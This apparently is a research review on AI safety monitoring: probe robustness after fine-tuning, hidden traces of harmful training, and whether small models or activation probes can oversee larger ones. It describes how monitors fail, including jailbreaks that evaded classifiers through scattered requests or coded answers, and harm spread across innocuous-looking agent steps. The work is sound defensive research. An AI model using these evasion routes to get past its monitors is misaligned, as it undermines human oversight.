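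Distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°, and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. On held-out types of XSTest prompt, the old probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. The size of the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC. Four families and 450 prompts are enough to detect a collapse like the one in Gemma 3, but not necessarily a small loss.

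The turning doesn't seem to be specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them turned about as far under distillation. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone.

New probes fitted to the successors performed slightly better than the original probes did on the base models, by 0.003 to 0.026 for the distilled models and 0.016 to 0.052 for the chat models. This is consistent with post-training making harmfulness easier for probes to detect.

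Reinforcement learning alone may change the representation much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In a preliminary check, activations for the same prompt were almost identical before and after reinforcement learning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. Together with the OLMo results, this suggests that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change, although other reinforcement learning runs could have larger effects.

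The old thresholds were less reliable than the rankings. On the distilled models, the probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Anyone reusing a probe would therefore need new labelled prompts to reset the threshold, even if the probe needs no retraining.

### Traces that safety training hides

Models that refuse equally often can still differ internally because of their earlier training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other was trained on harmful answers before receiving the same safety training. Afterwards, both rarely complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

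The researchers examined which words the models' activations pointed towards while they answered 800 prompts:

1. **Translate activations into words.** At each layer, a linear map estimated how an activation would affect the model's final output. The researchers kept the 20 words it favoured most.
2. **Judge the words.** A language model decided whether each word was relevant to the request and whether it named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. It didn't know which model the word came from.
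3. **Compare the counts.** The researchers averaged the number of such words over four points in the answer and over layers from 45% to 90% of the way through the network.

At all three sizes, the models with a history of harmful training had higher average counts. The largest average difference was in the 4B models, at 0.106 words, or about one extra word for every nine lists of 20. The difference was close to zero at the first layer and largest in the middle and later layers. It did not grow steadily with model size.

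The size of the difference depends on the translation method. With a simpler method that skips the linear map, the difference disappeared in the 0.5B models and shrank in the others. Using the original model's map for both members of a pair made the difference larger at every model size. This comparison is useful because separate maps could themselves create a difference between the models.

When both groups of models were given the same further harmful training, those that had already had some also became unsafe faster at first, at every size. The earlier training had therefore left some lasting effect, even though it did not show up in the refusal rates.

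It is less clear that the extra words represent hidden danger. One of the counted words was "phishing", which a model might well represent while refusing to help with phishing. The models also wrote their own refusals, and a model that discussed the request in more detail would represent more such words for the judge to count. The models with a harmful history had also trained on the same requests twice, once with harmful answers and once with safe ones. The extra training on these topics could have made the words more prominent, whether the answers were harmful or safe. Comparing these models with models trained on safe answers in both rounds would test this.

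## Can a small model oversee a larger one?

A small model can catch most of the openly harmful requests and answers that pass through a larger one. It is less reliable when recognising the harm takes specialised knowledge or means decoding a disguised request. Small models can contribute to oversight in three ways, and each depends differently on how early harmfulness becomes readable:

- **Text reader:** a separate small model reads the larger model's prompts and answers. The small model has to represent harm itself, so its size and training matter directly.
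- **Built-in probe:** a probe reads the larger model's own activations. The larger model represents the harm, so it makes little difference whether a small model could.
- **Planning:** developers probe small models to predict how well a probe on a larger model will work. The small models can be poor detectors, as long as probe error changes predictably with size.

### Small models as text readers

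A small model can process the same prompts as a larger one, so results for probes on small models also indicate how well those models could screen the larger model's prompts. Llorente-Saguer compared such probes with guard models on the same 1,420 prompts.

| Detector | Parameters | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
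| Probes on 12 small models (average) | 0.5–1.3 billion | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The probes did better than the largest guard model but worse than the other two. The gap narrowed when Llorente-Saguer wrapped each prompt in the chat format and read the activations at the last token. With this method, probes on four small assistants caught 90.8% on average, close to Llama Guard 3.

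This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the harmful prompts used to fit them came from AdvBench, as did 370 of the 670 harmful test prompts. Guard models also apply their developers' definitions of harm, which may not match the test labels.

The ranking changes on other prompts. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got an F1 of about 85 from their monitor on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, across their eight prompt collections. That roughly tied the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian (85.6) and beat Llama Guard 3 (79.6) and ShieldGemma (73.1), but was lower than WildGuard (88.9). Moving the monitor to an 8-billion-parameter Llama raised its F1 by only about three points, to 88.3.

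Llama Guard 3 ranks lower partly because of disguised prompts. Its F1 score on WildJailbreak was 67.8, compared with 94.7 for the monitor on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The choice of threshold probably matters too, since F1 depends on it.

Judging answers could be harder, because a larger model may write things that a smaller one doesn't understand. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested monitors on answers written by the 32-billion-parameter assistant Qwen2.5. For the last three columns of the table, each monitor scored an answer piece by piece, as the model would write it. The position of the first alarm is a share of the answer's length, and the median covers only answers that the monitor flagged.

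| Monitor | AUROC, full answer | Harmful answers flagged | Median first alarm | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B text reader | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 7B text reader | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Built-in probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Built-in probe, rolling | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |

This is good evidence that a small model can detect a larger one's harmful answers by reading the text. A guard model with an eighth of the parameters separated the larger model's harmful answers from its safe ones almost perfectly. It sometimes flagged answers very early, but probably in large part because it also reads the prompt, so the early flags don't show that it understood the answers. The fine-tuned 7B model did just as well on full answers but missed over two fifths of the harmful ones when judging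 them piece by piece. Training for the task evidently matters more here than size.

Judges that read only text do worse when they have to predict a model's answer from its written reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models could read the reasoning of seven models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and predict whether the final answer would be harmful. An 8-billion-parameter judge had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.81, with an average of 0.77, and a judge ten times as large averaged only 0.82. Probes that combined activations across the whole prompt and reasoning averaged more than 0.9. The probes were trained for this task and the judges were not, so some of the gap may come from training rather than access to activations.

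Text readers also have practical advantages. They don't need access to the larger model's weights, and developers can keep the same reader when they replace the larger model. An attack that changes how the larger model represents a request also doesn't necessarily change how the text reader represents it.

### A million messages

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and a monitor has the average result of Llorente-Saguer's probes, a 79.7% catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate:

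1. It catches 1,000 × 0.797 = 797 harmful messages and misses 203.
2. It raises 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms.
3. The share of alarms that are correct is 797 / (797 + 9,990) = 7.4%.

A higher catch rate barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. WildGuard would catch 996 of the harmful messages, but with the same 9,990 false alarms, only 9.1% of its alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be correct at a catch rate of 79.7%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 797 / 999,000, or about 0.08%. Llorente-Saguer's 750 harmless prompts would be too few to set a threshold for that rate, since a monitor that met it would flag fewer than one of them on average.

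A second, more accurate classifier can check the flagged messages. If it confirms 99% of the correct alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, 789 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so almost nine in ten are now correct. The second classifier can use a lot of compute per message, because it reads only about 1% of the messages.

This calculation assumes that the second classifier is at least as accurate on the falsely flagged messages as on ordinary ones. In practice, messages that one classifier gets wrong are often difficult for another, so more false alarms would remain than calculated. The combination works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes.

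### Probes built into the larger model

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared built-in probes with text readers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). The text readers were smaller models from the same family as the model they monitored. The researchers trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and measured detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

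| Detector on the larger model | Extra computation | Text reader with similar detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | None (worse than the smallest, at 0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the readers at 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the last layer, retrained | 4.25% | The reader at 25% |

All percentages are relative to the compute needed to run the larger model. The figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

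The first two probes differ in how they handle long prompts. A moving-average probe gives each token a score s_t and updates a running value:

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1).

The prompt's final score is the highest value that the moving average m reaches. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is only 0.01, because the harmful passage barely raises it. The moving average reaches 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999.

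The retrained layer gives some reason to prefer a built-in detector to a small text reader. On examples like its training data, it made larger errors than text readers that matched it on the test, where the prompts were different. Its accuracy therefore fell less when the prompts changed, which the researchers attribute to the larger model underneath it.

A built-in detector can also decide which prompts go to a more expensive classifier. If the detector costs c₁, the classifier costs c₂, and a fraction f of harmless prompts goes on to the classifier, the average cost is

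c₁ + f c₂.

If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the classifier is as large as the guarded model, and f = 5%, then the two stages together use 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. In the experiments, two-stage systems cut the compute used for classification by more than a factor of ten without much loss in detection.

But nobody had yet attacked these probes deliberately. The attacks in the test data came from people who were trying to break other models and didn't know about the probes. A two-stage system could be especially vulnerable, since an attacker who fools the low-compute first detector never faces the more compute-intensive second one.

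Anthropic later tested a two-stage system against attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A probe reads the activations at every token while the model writes its answer.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer so far.
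3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

The system therefore uses both a built-in probe and a small classifier that reads the text. In a month-long trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed about a fortieth of the computation that a single classifier would need to read every exchange. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the model's computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

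The probe and the small classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This was almost as good as the Haiku classifier and better than a text classifier about a third of Haiku's size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. This is probably because the probe and the Haiku classifier made fewer of the same mistakes, since their scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

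People then made about 198,000 attempts to break the full system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Only one method worked on more than five, and none worked on all eight. An older system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts.

These numbers are too small to establish that the new system is safer than the old one. At the old failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The test still largely resolves the earlier concern about two-stage systems, because using a probe that takes little compute as the first stage didn't make the system easy for attackers to get past.

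Built-in probes need little extra computation because the larger model has already computed the activations. Guan and colleagues estimate that their 4B text reader needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe. The saving disappears if a developer has to run the larger model again to get the activations. Outside companies that see only a model's text can't use a built-in probe. Developers also have to check the probe whenever they update the model, since training can rotate the harmfulness direction.

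### Planning a larger model's probe

Wu and Wei tested whether their size and label laws could predict how good a probe on a new model will be before a developer collects labels for it. They fitted the laws to at least three of the smallest models in a family and predicted probe error for the next size up. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, with size on a log scale, came within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

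Adding more model sizes to the fit improved its predictions. For Qwen2.5 with plentiful labels, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three sizes, and 10 of 12 were when it used six.

A margin of 0.02 is more useful on hard tasks than on easy ones. On the truth pairs, it is about a third of the largest Qwen2.5 model's error. On General harm, that model's fitted error floor is only 0.009, so a prediction could miss by twice that and still count as close. The laws also predict AUROC rather than the catch rate at a strict threshold.

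The laws can also help a developer choose between collecting more labels and probing a larger model. Wu and Wei measure cost as parameters in billions multiplied by labels, which reflects the computation needed to run the training examples through the model. One example starts with Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels each, and aims for an error of 0.13 on the truth pairs:

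| Option | Labels needed | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the 7B model | 14,900 | 113,000 |
| Move to the 14B model | 7,230 | 107,000 |

The 14B model is the better choice according to both the laws and the measurements. The predicted costs are close, but a developer who pays people to label examples would have a stronger reason to switch to the larger model, because it needs half as many labelled examples.

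In 45 cases where one option was at least twice as expensive as the other, the laws correctly predicted the cheaper one 73% of the time. A simpler rule, switching to the larger model once extra labels stop helping, was right 58% of the time. The difference is only about seven cases, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A developer who wants a built-in probe usually can't choose the model's size, because the probe has to go on the model that people use. The choice is more relevant to text readers, which run as separate models of whatever size the developer picks. For a built-in probe, the laws are probably most useful for estimating how many labels to collect and choosing the type of probe. For the 32B model, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels on the truth pairs, and it did so at 9,100.

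Each of these predictions is based on models of several sizes from the same family as the model being predicted. A developer who has only one small model, or only models from another family, can't rely on such predictions in the same way.

### Small models as teachers

A small model could also label the examples used to train a larger model's probe. Researchers call the general idea weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it as a way to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to train a larger one, and compared the result with the larger model trained on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

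PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that resembles safety judgements more than most of the others do.

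The student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what the task requires during pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their tests too easy, since pretraining text contains many human judgements and future models may learn things that no person has written down. This is less of a problem for ordinary kinds of harm, which people have written about extensively, than for new dangers that only a very capable model would recognise.

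Later work shows that the teacher's mistakes still matter. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error, which come mainly from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to generalise well and have realistic confidence in its predictions. Training the student for too long also makes it copy the teacher's errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why a teacher's accuracy alone can't predict how useful it will be. Their theory covers linear students trained with squared error, which includes some linear probes. In the simplest case,

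student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent.

A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. Suppose A is 2 and the teacher's squared error is 5. If the student can represent only 1 of the teacher's 5 units of error, its own error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent 4 of them, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

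This is a problem for labels about disguised harm. The larger model's probe may average out a small model's scattered mistakes, but if the small model labels every request in a certain code as harmless, the probe can easily learn that the code means "harmless", because the larger model probably represents the code itself. Li and Cai also prove that developers generally can't tell from unlabelled examples which teacher is better for a given student, so they still need some correct labels.

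Choosing which of the small model's labels to trust can help a great deal. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a filter to keep only the most trustworthy labels. In general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained on those labels performed about as well as students trained on correct ones. None of these tasks involves harm, and to work as well on harmfulness, a filter would have to detect cases where the small model fails to recognise harm.

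*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) comes closest to the probing case. It uses a weaker model's labels to train probes on a 224-million-parameter model, to select pretraining text for removal. Probes that labelled individual tokens outperformed the weaker model, but probes that labelled whole documents consistently did worse than it. This may be because token labels provide many more examples, so random mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

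### Harm that a small model can't recognise

A small text reader's clearest disadvantage is that it knows less. Some answers are dangerous because of a technical detail, and a model that doesn't know the subject can't tell the dangerous version from a harmless one. These specialised cases are rare, but they may also be the most serious. On the truth pairs, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had about three times the probe error of the largest even with a million labels, which suggests how large the disadvantage could be. A built-in probe at least reads a model that may have the knowledge, but the people or models that label its training examples need enough expertise to recognise the harm.

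Disguised requests create a similar problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could get past Anthropic's older classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model answer in coded language. A coded answer can look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. When one classifier checked the prompt and answer together, the rate of serious failures fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although the second figure is based on only two failures.

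Disguises also make the attacked model less useful. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. More capable models may handle disguises better, which would widen the gap between what they can answer and what a small model can decode. A built-in probe could have an advantage because a model that answers a coded request has presumably decoded it. But the model might not represent the request's meaning along the direction that the probe measures.

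### Thresholds and long tasks

Guan and colleagues also found that probe thresholds carry over poorly to new data. They set thresholds to flag 1% of safe answers, but on the test data their built-in probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8%, while the two text readers flagged 0.2% and 2.1%. For the million messages above, a 6.8% rate would produce about 68,000 false alarms instead of 9,990.

Adjusting a probe's threshold isn't always enough to make it work on a new dataset. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on the Aegis safety dataset. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the probe's AUROC was 0.31, meaning it usually ranked harmless examples above harmful ones. A classifier that also used changes in the probe's score during the model's reasoning reached 0.80 without any training on Aegis.

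In the same study, 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, had reasoning that seemed safe but an answer that was harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught only about 40% of these. A text reader could still catch the harm once the model wrote its answer, but that may be too late if the model is an agent that acts as it goes.

Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token passages, and an agent produces 100 such passages, or 100,000 tokens. If errors in different passages are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a threshold that suits short conversations could still interrupt a large share of long tasks.

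The experiments above mostly involve single requests or fairly short exchanges. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut the recorded jailbreaks to at most 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers. An agent can cause harm through a long series of actions that each look harmless, such as collecting pieces of information that are dangerous only in combination. Later activations can depend on all the earlier steps, so a built-in probe might detect the combination. A text reader might too, if it could read the whole record. Testing either would require labelled records of long tasks in which no single step reveals the harm.
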